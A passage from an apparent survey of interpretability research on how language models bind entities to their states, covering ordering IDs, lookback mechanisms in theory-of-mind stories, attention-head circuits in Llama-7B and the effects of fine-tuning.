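The formula also multiplies the vector's original coordinates by four, so it changes the vector even at zero steps. A simpler edit adds the average difference, within the subspace, between the first box and a later one. This avoids the scaling and had similar effects.

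The experiment has limits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that order alone predicts a model's behaviour poorly in lists of seven. Dai and colleagues found that the edits raised the scores of other states about twice as much in Float-7B, a model with extra training on code. They suggest that such training strengthens the use of order, but they set α to 5 for that model, so a stronger edit could explain the difference.

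The model also records order when the text states no relation to bind. One set of texts mentioned objects and boxes together without relating them, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". Their positions along the direction were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original lists.

### Why a moved activation keeps its number

This account is compatible with the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt found, because the model processes the text before the experiment swaps the names' positions. If the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" already encode "second", they still match after the swap. Changing that number would require reordering the text and running the model again.

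The average differences between IDs don't settle the question either. Averaging keeps whatever all second pairs have in common. Suppose a pair's mark consists of an arbitrary tag τ, an order number *o* and a token position *p*. The difference between the first two marks is then

$$\Delta(1)=(\tau_1-\tau_0)+(o_1-o_0)+(p_1-p_0).$$

In the CAPITALS texts, every name and country is a single token, so the second pair has the same tag, number and position in every text. We therefore can't tell which of the three is responsible for the measured difference.

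If the identifiers were arbitrary tags, there would be no reason for equal steps in one direction to lead from each one to the next in list order. In the edits to the box lists, equal steps had roughly this effect, which favours the view that the identifiers are numbers.

A second test would use texts in which an entity and its state have different positions in the order of mention. In "Alice and Bob are friends. Bob lives in Thailand and Alice in France," France is the second country but belongs to the first person. France would match Bob if each word were marked only with its own position, but it would have Alice's mark if each pair shared one. Feng and Steinhardt's PARALLEL texts can't serve as this test because, although they name all the people before any of the countries, "respectively" pairs the first name with the first country.

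Dai and colleagues came close to such a test in 2026, when they read the marks from the states in the text itself. Some of their texts give one country each for a window, a glass and a keyboard, then add that the window was designed in Germany. Germany is the fourth country in the text but belongs to the first object. A linear readout of the activations at such states could still recover the number of the right object. The state's mark therefore seems to follow the position of its entity rather than the position of the state. The identifier would then be a tag that the entity and state share, and its value would come from the order in which the text introduces the entities.

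That result comes from decoding, so it doesn't show that the model uses the number. Dai and colleagues tested another change to the texts and found causal evidence as well. They shuffled the order of the facts about the second and third entities but kept the original order for the first. Readouts trained on the original texts still worked on the shuffled ones, and vice versa, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of around 0.8. Shifting the numbers inside the model also still changed its answers as predicted.

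They also tested whether the activations hold exact numbers. Readouts predicted uneven sequences such as 1, 5, 30, 100 almost as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, so they concluded that the model stores order rather than exact values. But they tried only increasing sequences. With so few positions to tell apart, a readout that uses several directions might also fit a scrambled sequence, so this test is weak evidence for order.

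### Order of mention or token position?

Bob can be the second person in a text whether his name is the tenth token or the hundredth. In the 2024 experiments, though, the clauses all had about the same length, so later boxes also stood at later token positions. Dai and colleagues used three controls to separate the two:

- They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box to a later position without changing the order. The boxes' coordinates along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.
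- They began lists with one or two copies of the same clause. The second distinct box in one text then stood at the same token position as the third in another. The direction still separated the boxes by order.
- They inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. If one step along the direction meant a fixed number of tokens, it would now point to an "ah". The edits still moved the answer to the second state, the third and so on.

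ID differences transferred successfully from PARALLEL to CAPITALS, which is also evidence that they don't record token position. The names are only a word or so apart in PARALLEL but a whole sentence apart in CAPITALS, so differences that recorded token positions should have transferred badly.

### What the model counts

Order of mention could still mean the order of names or the order of facts. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, distinguished the two using lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou measured how the vector at the last token of the prompt changes when the question is about the second fact instead of the first, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to that vector when the question is about Petra in a new list should make the model answer "amaranth". Zhou did the same for every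 other pair of positions in the list.

In some lists, one fact had two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. A shift that starts from second place should change the answer to a question about Carol if the model counts facts, whereas the shift should have to start from third place if the model counts names.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
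|---|---|---|---|
| Shift moves the answer to the intended fact in a new list | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Two subjects in one fact, shift chosen by order of facts | 65.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| Two subjects in one fact, shift chosen by order of names | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lead of order over token distance when they disagree | 72.1 points | 58.9 points | 28.4 points |

Random vectors of the same length moved the answer to the intended fact in at most 0.01 percent of cases. The last row comes from lists in which Zhou lengthened some facts or inserted filler, so the fact at the expected place in the order was no longer the fact at the expected distance from the question. The shift selected the fact at the expected place far more often.

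The model also has to match the question against the facts before it can find the place. Shifts that Zhou computed from prompts listing only the names, in the same order but without the facts, moved the answer in at most 3.9 percent of cases.

Swapping the order of the facts gives further evidence that the shift represents a place in the list and not a person. In lists of two facts, Zhou measured the shift from a question about one person to a question about the other, then swapped the two facts and measured it again. The shift nearly reversed, with a cosine between −0.82 and −0.93 in the three models, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. It would have stayed the same if it represented the people.

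The results for Llama are much weaker than those for Qwen, but they don't show that Llama lacks the order number. In 96.2 percent of cases where the order of facts and the order of names disagreed, Llama's vector for the question was closer to the average for the right fact than to the average for the name's place. Zhou's edit changes one vector at one layer, which may be too little to redirect the answer.

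The shifts also become less reliable as lists grow. In Qwen, the success rate was 75.6 percent with four facts, 50.4 percent with six and 33.7 percent with eight. In the longest lists, the vectors for the last two places were only 44 percent as far apart as those for the first two in Qwen, and 13 percent as far apart in Gemma. Similar crowding in Llama-2-7B would explain why equal steps through the box lists tended to overshoot near the end.

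### Where the order number comes from

If models build the order number from information about token positions, limiting that information should weaken the order number. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, tested this on three small models of the same size, trained with the same settings. The first uses rotary position embeddings in every layer. In the second, half of the layers attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third has the same restriction and also lacks rotary embeddings in the layers that attend to the whole text.

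Enouen and Galhotra patched activations between lists of objects in boxes and counted how often the answer followed the position in the list. In the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, this happened in 17.6 percent of cases for the first model, 19.4 percent for the second and 10.0 percent for the third. The word in the question determined 68.6 percent of the third model's answers, compared with 56.6 percent of the first's. Probes suggested that the third model's activations also represented position less well.

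In a comparison of 22 publicly available models, every model that applies rotary embeddings uniformly across layers relied more on order of mention, relative to the words themselves, than every model that varies them between layers. Order of mention is therefore a common identifier, but how much a model depends on it varies with its architecture.

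## How does a later question find the bound state?

When a model reaches a question about Carla's cup, it has already numbered the people, containers and drinks in the story. It still has to find the right drink among the earlier tokens and bring it to the last token, where it predicts the answer. Prakash and colleagues propose that it first uses the names in the question to retrieve the number of the right drink, then uses that number to retrieve the word. Both steps use the same kind of retrieval, called a lookback.

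### The parts of a lookback

A lookback begins with a source reference, a piece of information that identifies something in the text. In the restaurant story, the source references are ordering IDs, such as the one at "Carla" that marks her as the second character. Attention copies the reference to two later tokens. One copy, the address, goes to a token that holds the payload, which is information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a token further on, where the model will use the payload.

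An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, and the addresses at earlier tokens supply the keys. The pointer and the correct address come from the same source, so their query and key have a high dot product. The head attends to the token with that address and copies its payload to the later token. Programmers call this dereferencing a pointer, which means reading the contents of the memory location it refers to.

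Some invented numbers show how one such step works. Let (1, 0) stand for "first" and (0, 1) for "second". The address at each drink has two parts, one for the character and one for the container. Bob and the bottle both come first, and Carla and the cup both come second, so the keys at the two drinks are

$$\mathbf k_{\text{beer}}=(1,0,1,0),\qquad \mathbf k_{\text{coffee}}=(0,1,0,1).$$

A question about Carla's cup produces the pointer (0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose the head's query matrix triples it, so that **q** = (0, 3, 0, 3). The dot product is 0 with the key at "beer" and 6 with the key at "coffee". Dividing by the square root of the key length, which is 2, gives scores of 0 and 3. If we ignore all other tokens, the attention weight on "coffee" is

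$$\alpha_{\text{coffee}}=\frac{e^{3}}{e^{0}+e^{3}}\approx 0.95,$$

and the weight on "beer" is about 0.05. The payload in this step is the drink's own ordering ID, (1, 0) for beer and (0, 1) for coffee. The head therefore delivers

$$0.05\,(1,0)+0.95\,(0,1)=(0.05,\,0.95),$$

which is almost exactly the mark for the second drink. A later head can use this result as a new pointer and bring back the word "coffee".

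In this example the pointer and the address are the same vector, but in a real model they only have to match after the head has applied its query and key matrices. Lee and colleagues showed this with a single attention head that they trained on an artificial retrieval task. The head received 16 vectors, each of which combined a payload with some identifying features. It then received a selector, a vector that encoded the features of one of the 16 in a different way and left out the payload. When the features were two-valued, the head returned the right payload 99 percent of the time, so it had learned to match the two encodings.

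Lookbacks resemble induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions Carla Gomez and later repeats the name "Carla". A head in an earlier layer copies "Carla" to the position of "Gomez". At the second "Carla", the induction head attends to "Gomez" because the copy stored there matches, so the model predicts "Gomez" again. The stored copy works like a lookback's address, and "Gomez" works like its payload.

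A lookback differs from an induction head in how it gets its pointer. An induction head needs no second copy of the reference, because the later token already is "Carla", whereas in a lookback attention has to copy the reference to both places. Llama answers from the colon after the word "Answer", which has no connection with Carla or the cup until attention brings their ordering IDs there. Prakash and colleagues consider this difference fundamental. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, put more weight on the similarity to other known circuits. They see the lookback as one instance of a common pattern in which a model retrieves a value from the source text when needed.

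### The CausalToM stories

To test their proposal, Prakash and colleagues created a dataset called CausalToM. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Each story has two characters, who each fill one container with one drink. The names come from lists of 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 drinks.

Existing benchmarks for theory of mind were hard to use for interchange interventions, which need pairs of texts that differ in one chosen respect. In one story from the benchmark BigToM, for example, opening a gate releases floodwater, and the rest of the story no longer makes sense if the gate stays closed. In CausalToM, researchers can change any name, container or drink without affecting the rest of the story.

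Every prompt begins with six rules. They state that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The story comes next, followed by a question such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" Either character can be paired with either container, so there are four possible questions.

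This section covers stories that don't mention whether the characters can see each other. The right answer is the drink if the question asks about a character and their own container, and "unknown" otherwise. Characters' beliefs about their own containers are true in these stories, so the task mainly tests binding. When a story adds that one character can watch the other, the model uses a third lookback, the visibility lookback, to update the watching character's beliefs.

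Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered about 95 percent of the questions correctly. The experiments use only stories that it got right.

### Bob and Carla, step by step

Prakash and colleagues wrote out their hypothesis as a short algorithm. For the question about Carla's cup, it runs as follows:

1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
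2. At "beer", attention collects copies of the IDs of Bob and the bottle. At "coffee", it collects copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup. These copies are the addresses, and they sit beside each drink's own ID.
3. In the question, the tokens "Carla" and "cup" receive the IDs that the same words have in the story. Attention then moves both IDs to the final colon, where they serve as pointers.
4. The pointers match the addresses at "coffee". The model retrieves the payload there, which is the ID for the second drink. This is the binding lookback.
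5. The ID for the second drink now becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and the model retrieves the word. This is the answer lookback.

The model therefore retrieves information from "coffee" twice, first the drink's number and then the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues compare this to a double pointer in the programming language C, which is a pointer to another pointer. The task doesn't require two steps, because a head that has found the right token could bring back the word immediately, so the evidence for two steps has to come from the model's activations.

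On their project page, Prakash and colleagues point to a precedent for the second step in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That paper found that models track entities mainly by references to position, and that one part of the process turns such a reference into the word itself.

Even with ordering IDs, the model still has to match words in the third step. To give the "Carla" in the question the right ID, it has to connect her with the "Carla" in the story. The algorithm does this by looking up the name in a table of names and IDs, but the proposal doesn't specify how the model performs this lookup.

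### Which tokens hold the references

The first experiments traced how information moves through the model. In one example, the question is what Bob believes, but the story is about David and Carla, so the model answers "unknown". In the counterfactual text, Bob replaces David. Copying the vectors for Bob from the counterfactual run into the original run changed the answer to "beer". Prakash and colleagues repeated this layer by layer for characters, containers and drinks.

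Information about the drink moved directly from its own token to the final token in the later layers. Information about the character and the container moved from the story to the same words in the question, then to the final token, where information about the drink later replaced it. These routes fit the algorithm, but they don't show what the vectors carry. A vector at "Carla" could carry her name, her ordering ID or both.

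The next experiments used pairs of texts for which these possibilities lead to different answers. In the main tests the original answer is "coffee", and each part of the algorithm makes its own prediction:

| Part of the algorithm | Tokens patched | Predicted answer | Layers where the model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source references | Characters and containers in the story, with the drinks frozen | beer | 20 to 34 |
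| Addresses and payload of the binding lookback | Drinks in the story | beer | 33 to 38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | Final colon | beer | 34 to 52 |
| Payload of the answer lookback | Final colon | tea | After 56 |

**Addresses and payload.** To test what the drink tokens hold, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual story with the same two events in reverse order. Carla fills the cup with coffee, and then Bob fills the bottle with beer. They copied the vector at "beer" in this story to "beer" in the original, and did the same for "coffee". This swaps the two tokens' ordering IDs without changing the words.

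The question is still about the second character and the second container. After the patch, the token with those IDs is "beer", so the algorithm predicts that answer. The model's output matched this prediction most closely when the patch was between layers 33 and 38. Patches in much earlier layers didn't have this effect, which is consistent with the vectors there holding the word but not yet the IDs.

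This experiment shows that the drinks' tokens carry IDs that affect the answer, but it can't separate the address from the payload because the patch replaces the IDs of the character, the container and the drink together. After the patch, the pointers still lead to a token marked as the second drink, but the word at that token is now "beer", so the answer changes.

The upper limit of layer 38 is also hard to explain. According to the algorithm, the answer lookback uses the drink's ID again between layers 52 and 56. A patch at layer 45 should therefore still change the answer, because the final token would attend to the drink with the second ID, which would now be "beer". The weaker agreement after layer 38 suggests that the second lookback also uses some cue that this patch doesn't change, or that the algorithm is incomplete in some other way.

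**Source references.** In the algorithm, both the addresses and the pointers come from the characters and containers in the story. Prakash and colleagues tested this with a counterfactual that swaps the order of the characters and containers and has two new drinks. They patched the vectors of the characters and containers, giving Bob and the bottle the IDs for second place and Carla and the cup the IDs for first place.

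If this is all the patch does, the answer should not change. The drinks' tokens collect their addresses from the characters and containers, and the question gets its pointers from them too. Changing the source changes both copies in the same way, so they still match at "coffee". To see an effect, one has to stop one of the copies from changing. Prakash and colleagues did this by freezing the drinks' tokens, which means keeping their vectors at the values from the original run. In the following table, the first number in each pair is the character's ID and the second is the container's:

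| Intervention | Address at "beer" | Address at "coffee" | Pointers from the question | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | coffee |
| IDs exchanged in the story | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | coffee |
| IDs exchanged, drinks frozen | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | beer |

The results matched the table's predictions. With the drinks frozen, patches between layers 20 and 34 changed the answer to "beer". Without freezing, the model rarely gave that answer. On its own, the second result could mean that the patch had no effect. But the same patch changed the answer when the drinks were frozen, so it must have changed the pointers. Without freezing, the addresses change along with the pointers, so the model still gives the original answer.

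Feng and Steinhardt ran a similar test in which they swapped binding IDs, but they changed the two sides of a pair separately. Here a single change at the source reaches both sides through the model's own computation, which is evidence that the two marks are copies of one reference.

In a question about Carla's cup, the character and the container have the same number, so it isn't clear whether the model needs both. Prakash and colleagues therefore also used questions whose answer is "unknown". In the restaurant story, one such question is what Bob believes the cup contains. The question's pointers are 1 for Bob and 2 for the cup, a combination that matches neither drink's address. If a patch changes Bob's ID from 1 to 2, both pointers match the address at "coffee", and the model should answer "coffee".

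Patching the characters and containers in this way, either in the story or in the question, could change the answer from "unknown" to the drink that the algorithm predicts. The model therefore keeps separate references to the character and the container and uses both.

As written, the algorithm covers only the two cases in which the pointers match an address completely, so it doesn't explain how the model arrives at "unknown". With the invented vectors from above, a question about Bob's belief about the cup would match each drink halfway, and the head would split its attention equally between them. The model would then need another way to detect that neither match is good enough.

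### Why the answer "beer" matters

The last two rows of the experiments table come from the patch at the final colon described earlier. In the counterfactual, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, yet patching the middle layers makes the model output "beer", which it doesn't output in either run without the patch.

The counterfactual story doesn't contain the word "beer", because both of its drinks are new, so the vector that Prakash and colleagues copied from it can't have carried the word. The model must have fetched the word from the original story after the patch, and the vector can only have determined which drink it fetched.

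This result rules out the simplest account of retrieval, in which attention finds the answer and copies it directly to the final token. Damage to the vector is also unlikely to explain the result, because it would not produce "beer" in nearly all of the 80 pairs and then "tea" a few layers later.

The slides for the conference talk on *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, print a pair of stories in full. Both open with "Carla and Bob are working in a busy restaurant", although Carla acts second in the original. The order of names in that sentence is the same in both stories, so it can't explain the change to "beer". The stories differ in the order in which the characters fill their containers.

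The result leaves open whether the reference in the vector is an ordering ID. Every story follows the same template, so the first drink is at about the same token position in both texts, and a reference to that position would also lead to "beer". The evidence against a positional reference comes from the filler experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Zhou.

It is also unclear which ordering ID the vector holds. Prakash and colleagues interpret it as the drink's ID, which would mean that the binding lookback is complete by layer 34. But in CausalToM the first character always uses the first container and the first drink. A vector holding the IDs of Carla and the cup from the counterfactual, both 1, would therefore also match the address at "beer" and produce the same answer. The patch at the colon shows that the model uses a reference before it has the word, but it gives less direct evidence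 for two separate lookbacks. A better test would use stories that introduce the drinks in a different order from the people, so that the drink's ID and the person's ID would lead to different answers.

The reference takes up only a small part of the vector. Each residual vector in this model has 8,192 dimensions, but patching a 20-dimensional subspace was enough to transfer the pointer, and 33 dimensions were enough to transfer the answer word. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) warns that a subspace that passes such a test may be a good fit but not the one the model uses, which is a reason for caution about the exact dimensions. The change from "coffee" to "beer" doesn't depend on them, since it also occurs when the patch replaces the whole vector, which requires no training.

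### Larger models, a third character and other stories

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM and chose those that answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly both with and without statements about who can see whom. Only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct met this condition. In the stories without such statements, the Qwen model scored about 96 percent and the 405B model about 88 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35 percent, and Llama-2-7B about 1 percent.

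They repeated the experiments on the two additional models, using 80 pairs for each, and found the same pattern of pointers, addresses and payloads, so the mechanism isn't limited to one model or one company's models. They lacked the computing resources to search for subspaces, so the replications show which tokens and layers matter but not how compact the references are.

Smaller models may have lookbacks despite their low scores. A model can bind the drinks correctly and still fail to follow the task's six rules or to recognise when a character has no belief. Dai and colleagues found ordering IDs in Llama-2-7B, which has the lowest score here, when they gave it simpler lists of boxes. The experiments on CausalToM don't cover such models because they give too few correct answers to work with.

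A longer version of the stories has three characters, three containers and three drinks. The larger Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could all answer questions about these stories when there were no statements about visibility. Prakash and colleagues ran the interventions only on the Qwen model, which again used a binding lookback and an answer lookback. The third drink makes the test stricter because the patched model has to output the predicted drink rather than another wrong one. If there were only two drinks, any patch that steers the model away from the right one would leave the predicted drink as the only alternative.

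Prakash and colleagues used the more varied stories in the BigToM benchmark to pair two unrelated stories with different kinds of answer. In one example, the original story's first state is "oat milk" and its second is "almond milk", which is the right answer. In the counterfactual story, the right answer is the first state, "thrilling plot". They copied the vector at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the vector holds a reference to the first state, the model should now answer "oat milk".

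The model did so when the patch was between layers 33 and 51, which is close to the range in the restaurant stories. When the patch was after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot". These results are stronger evidence for an abstract reference than the restaurant stories provide, because a vector from the "thrilling plot" story led the model to a particular kind of milk, even though the two texts share neither their topic nor the wording of their answers. Since the stories don't follow one strict template, it is also harder to explain the result by a fixed token position.

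In a second experiment, the original text asked about a character who didn't appear in its story, so the model answered "unknown". Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the character's name in the question with one from a run in which that character did appear. Patches between layers 9 and 28 made the model answer with the state of the object in the question. This fits the idea that the name had acquired an ordering ID in the other run, which could then serve as a pointer. BigToM's stories are too irregular for the full set of experiments, so Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

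The pointer of the answer lookback does the same job in both datasets, but the subspaces that hold it are largely different, which the algorithm doesn't predict. Llama may therefore encode "first state" differently in short restaurant stories and in the BigToM stories. A researcher who found the pointer's directions in one dataset could not rely on them to find it in the other.

This contrasts with Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, which transferred from sentences about fruit to sentences about capital cities. The two findings may be compatible. Feng and Steinhardt changed the marks at the names and states in the text, while the subspaces here belong to the final token, which also holds information about the question and the form of the answer. They also used different models, and their sentences were short in both tasks.

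The method for finding subspaces could also exaggerate the difference, because it keeps as few directions as possible. If the model stores copies of the same reference in several directions, the method could keep different ones for each dataset. Patching only the restaurant subspace between two BigToM stories would test this. If the pointer still moved, the two datasets would share more of their encoding than the selected directions suggest.

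### From short stories to retrieval in general

The stories in CausalToM have two or three groups of entities, which may be the easiest case for retrieval by order. With two groups, every entity is either the first or the last of its kind. The weakness that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in the middle of longer lists also appears in Gemma-2-2B. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), order described that model's retrieval well for the first three of ten groups and the last, but not for the six in between. The test with three characters can't reveal this problem, because its only middle group is the second.

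Lookbacks may also not be the only route to an answer, even in short texts. Steele and colleagues compared beliefs that the text states, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", with beliefs that the model has to infer from what Anna saw. They found that both kinds end up in overlapping subspaces, but only the inferred kind depends on what the text says about visibility. They conclude that a stated belief reaches this subspace directly, without a lookback. Their evidence is against a lookback that depends on visibility, but it doesn't show whether the model retrieves the colour by matching ordering IDs.

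That would require looking at queries and keys, as Steele and colleagues acknowledge when they compare their mechanism with the lookback's pointer. The same limit applies to the main experiments on CausalToM. Replacing residual vectors shows where the references are and how they affect the answer, but it doesn't directly show an attention head matching a pointer to an address, the step that gives the lookback its name. Oh and Demberg came closer to testing this step in Gemma-2-9B, using texts in which two boxes swap their contents. They copied only the attention pattern of a group of heads from one run to another, and the model's answer shifted towards the object at the position those heads now attended to.

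## Which attention heads carry out the retrieval?

Attention heads move the information in a lookback, and a large model has thousands of them. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that can still do a task when the rest are disabled. Researchers found the first circuits for binding before the lookback was proposed, and those circuits already contain some of its steps.

### Early circuits

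Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the components that fetch the values of variables in equations. They first listed desiderata, or requirements for how the right components should behave under patching. Suppose a text sets *x* to 3 and *y* to 5 and asks for *x* + *y*. Copying the activations of components that carry the values from a text where *x* is 4 should change the answer from 8 to 9. Copying their activations from a text that asks for *x* − *y* should change nothing, because the values are the same.

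A trained mask selected nine attention heads and one MLP that met both requirements, even for an arithmetic operation absent from the training examples. When trained with only the first requirement, the mask instead selected a cluster of late-layer MLPs, and copying these also changed the answer when only the operation differed. Those MLPs probably carry something close to the finished result. The second requirement excludes such components, because copying a result always changes the answer, regardless of how the result was produced.

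### Four groups of heads in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced a longer route through Llama-7B. Each test text lists seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ends with a prompt such as "Box F contains the". The model completes 66 percent of the texts correctly, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the objects.

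Their main method was path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. For each text, Prakash and colleagues made a noise text with different objects, labels and question. They sent a head's output from the noise run to one chosen recipient and measured the change in the probability *p* of the right object:

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

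If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. The most negative scores mark the connections that the model depends on most.

They worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that directly raise the score of the right object, then the heads that influence those, and so on. After removing heads that contributed little, they had four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

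| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's label in the list | Information from the label's own clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | The same label in the question | The right object's place in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | That place, which shapes the value fetchers' queries |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | The object itself |

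The circuit contains 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024. The total of 72 is higher because it counts a head once for each token where it acts. One head in layer 11, for example, belongs to three groups.

Prakash and colleagues tested what each group carries with the same kind of reasoning as in the "beer" experiment. In one example, the original text lists a cross as its third object and asks about the first box, which contains a document. The counterfactual text lists other objects and asks about the third box. If a head carries the place of the answer, patching it should produce "cross", which is wrong for both texts. By this test, 14 of the position detectors and five of the position transmitters carry the place. All 40 value fetchers carry the object.

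The structure readers are less well understood. They responded to none of the tests for object, label or place, so they are named only for where they attend. Disabling them in the full model lowers accuracy from 66 to 58 percent, while disabling the position detectors lowers it to 4 percent.

The value fetchers play the same role as the answer lookback, since they use a position in the list to find a word. The position reaches them differently than in the restaurant story, where each drink comes after its character and container, so its token can collect references to both. In "The apple is in Box F", the object comes first, so its token can't contain information about which box follows. The label "F" comes later and can gather information about its clause, which the position detectors then bring to the "F" in the question. This suggests how a word in a question might get its ordering ID,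 a step that the lookback algorithm handles with a lookup table.

Prakash and colleagues also tested what kind of positional information the position transmitters carry. When the counterfactual text contained filler before the list, after it or inside a clause, patching these heads produced the predicted object in 34 to 38 percent of cases. The rate fell to 25 percent when the counterfactual list began with an extra pair that they did not count when predicting the object, and to 18 percent when the relevant clause said that the object was *not* in the box. They speculated that the model numbers the pairs from the start of the text and also represents how each object relates to its box. Zhou's later evidence that models count facts, not names or tokens, fits the idea that the model numbers the pairs.

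### How much of the model's work the circuit does

Prakash and colleagues then disabled every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with an average, while leaving all the MLPs in place. Accuracy stayed at 66 percent, giving the circuit a faithfulness (its accuracy divided by the full model's) of 1.00. Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right.

A circuit can score perfectly and still leave out some of the heads involved. Without the value fetchers, the circuit's accuracy is zero, but the full model still gets 19 percent right. Without the position transmitters, the circuit gets 2 percent right and the full model 23 percent. Heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to do some of the same work, perhaps as backups that become active only when the usual heads fail.

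### The same heads after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on more specific data. The 2024 paper compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations with users, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic problems. Of the two arithmetic models, only Goat was fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additions to the weights. Fine-tuning on arithmetic made both models much better at tracking what is in each box, and the paper tries to explain why.

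Prakash and colleagues tested the 72 heads from Llama-7B in the other models without any adjustment:

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the Llama-7B circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

In Goat and FLoat, these heads alone outperform the whole of Llama-7B. The same groups of heads still carry places and objects, so fine-tuning seems to have improved an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

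The improved models also use more heads. Searches in Goat and FLoat each found a circuit of 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues describe these circuits as approximate supersets of the original, but each contains only 54 of the original 72 heads. Most of the missing heads are value fetchers. Each circuit keeps 27 of the 40 value fetchers and 27 of the 32 heads in the other three groups.

Goat's circuit also works in Llama-7B, where it is 77 percent accurate, compared with 66 percent for the full model. Disabling the other heads thus improves Llama-7B's accuracy, probably because some of them make the right answer less likely.

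Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to locate the source of the improvement. They gave the same text to Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model, either Goat or FLoat, then copied the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B's performance to the fine-tuned model's level, and copying the position transmitters' output produced a substantial gain. Such gains are possible only if the models encode information in similar ways.

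Copying the value fetchers' output produces the larger gain, but it is less informative because that output comes after the object has been retrieved and includes the benefit of every earlier improvement. The position transmitters act before the retrieval. When they supply a better signal, Llama-7B's own value fetchers find the right object more often, so at least part of the improvement must come from a clearer record of the object's position.

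### What the queries and keys match on

Path patching identifies important heads but doesn't show which features make a query match a key. Lee and colleagues, who found separate parts for order and for the word in queries and keys, developed a method for this. They take a query **q** and two keys that differ in one feature. In **k**⁺ the feature matches the query, and in **k**⁻ it doesn't. Averaging over many texts gives what they call the contrastive covariance:

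$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\big[\mathbf q\,(\mathbf k^{+})^{\top}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathbf q\,(\mathbf k^{-})^{\top}\big].$$

Invented numbers show why the subtraction isolates the feature. Let the first number in each vector stand for order, with 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The second number stands for something unrelated and is always 2 in queries and 3 in keys. A question about the first pair gives **q** = (1, 2), **k**⁺ = (1, 3) and **k**⁻ = (−1, 3), and a question about the second pair reverses the sign of each first number. Averaging over both questions gives

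$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unrelated part cancels, however large it is. The singular value decomposition $\Delta C=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ then gives the directions that carry the feature, with query directions in *U* and key directions in *V*. The number of large values in Σ shows how many dimensions the feature takes up.

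Lee and colleagues isolated order by shuffling the list of boxes while always asking about the same object, then comparing the box in the right place with the other boxes. They isolated the word by comparing a box that held the jam they asked about with the same box in a copy of the text where "pen" had replaced "jam". The subspace for order was small and the one for the word was larger, and both seemed to stay the same size however many objects the texts contained.

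They tested these subspaces by exchanging the relevant part of the keys at two boxes:

$$\mathbf k_a'=\mathbf k_a+VV^{\top}(\mathbf k_b-\mathbf k_a),$$

with the reverse change at box *b*. These were the exchanges that drew attention to the wrong box. Exchanging random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The test questions asked about objects that had played no part in finding the order subspace, so that subspace doesn't depend on a particular word.

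Because an attention score is a dot product, it splits exactly into a part from order, a part from the word and a remainder. In one text that Lee and colleagues analysed, one head's scores depended more on the word than on order, possibly because the word subspace is larger. The order part also gave some weight to one wrong box, and the word part gave some to a different wrong box. These errors are easy to miss in the final attention weights. Part of the scores came from the remainder.

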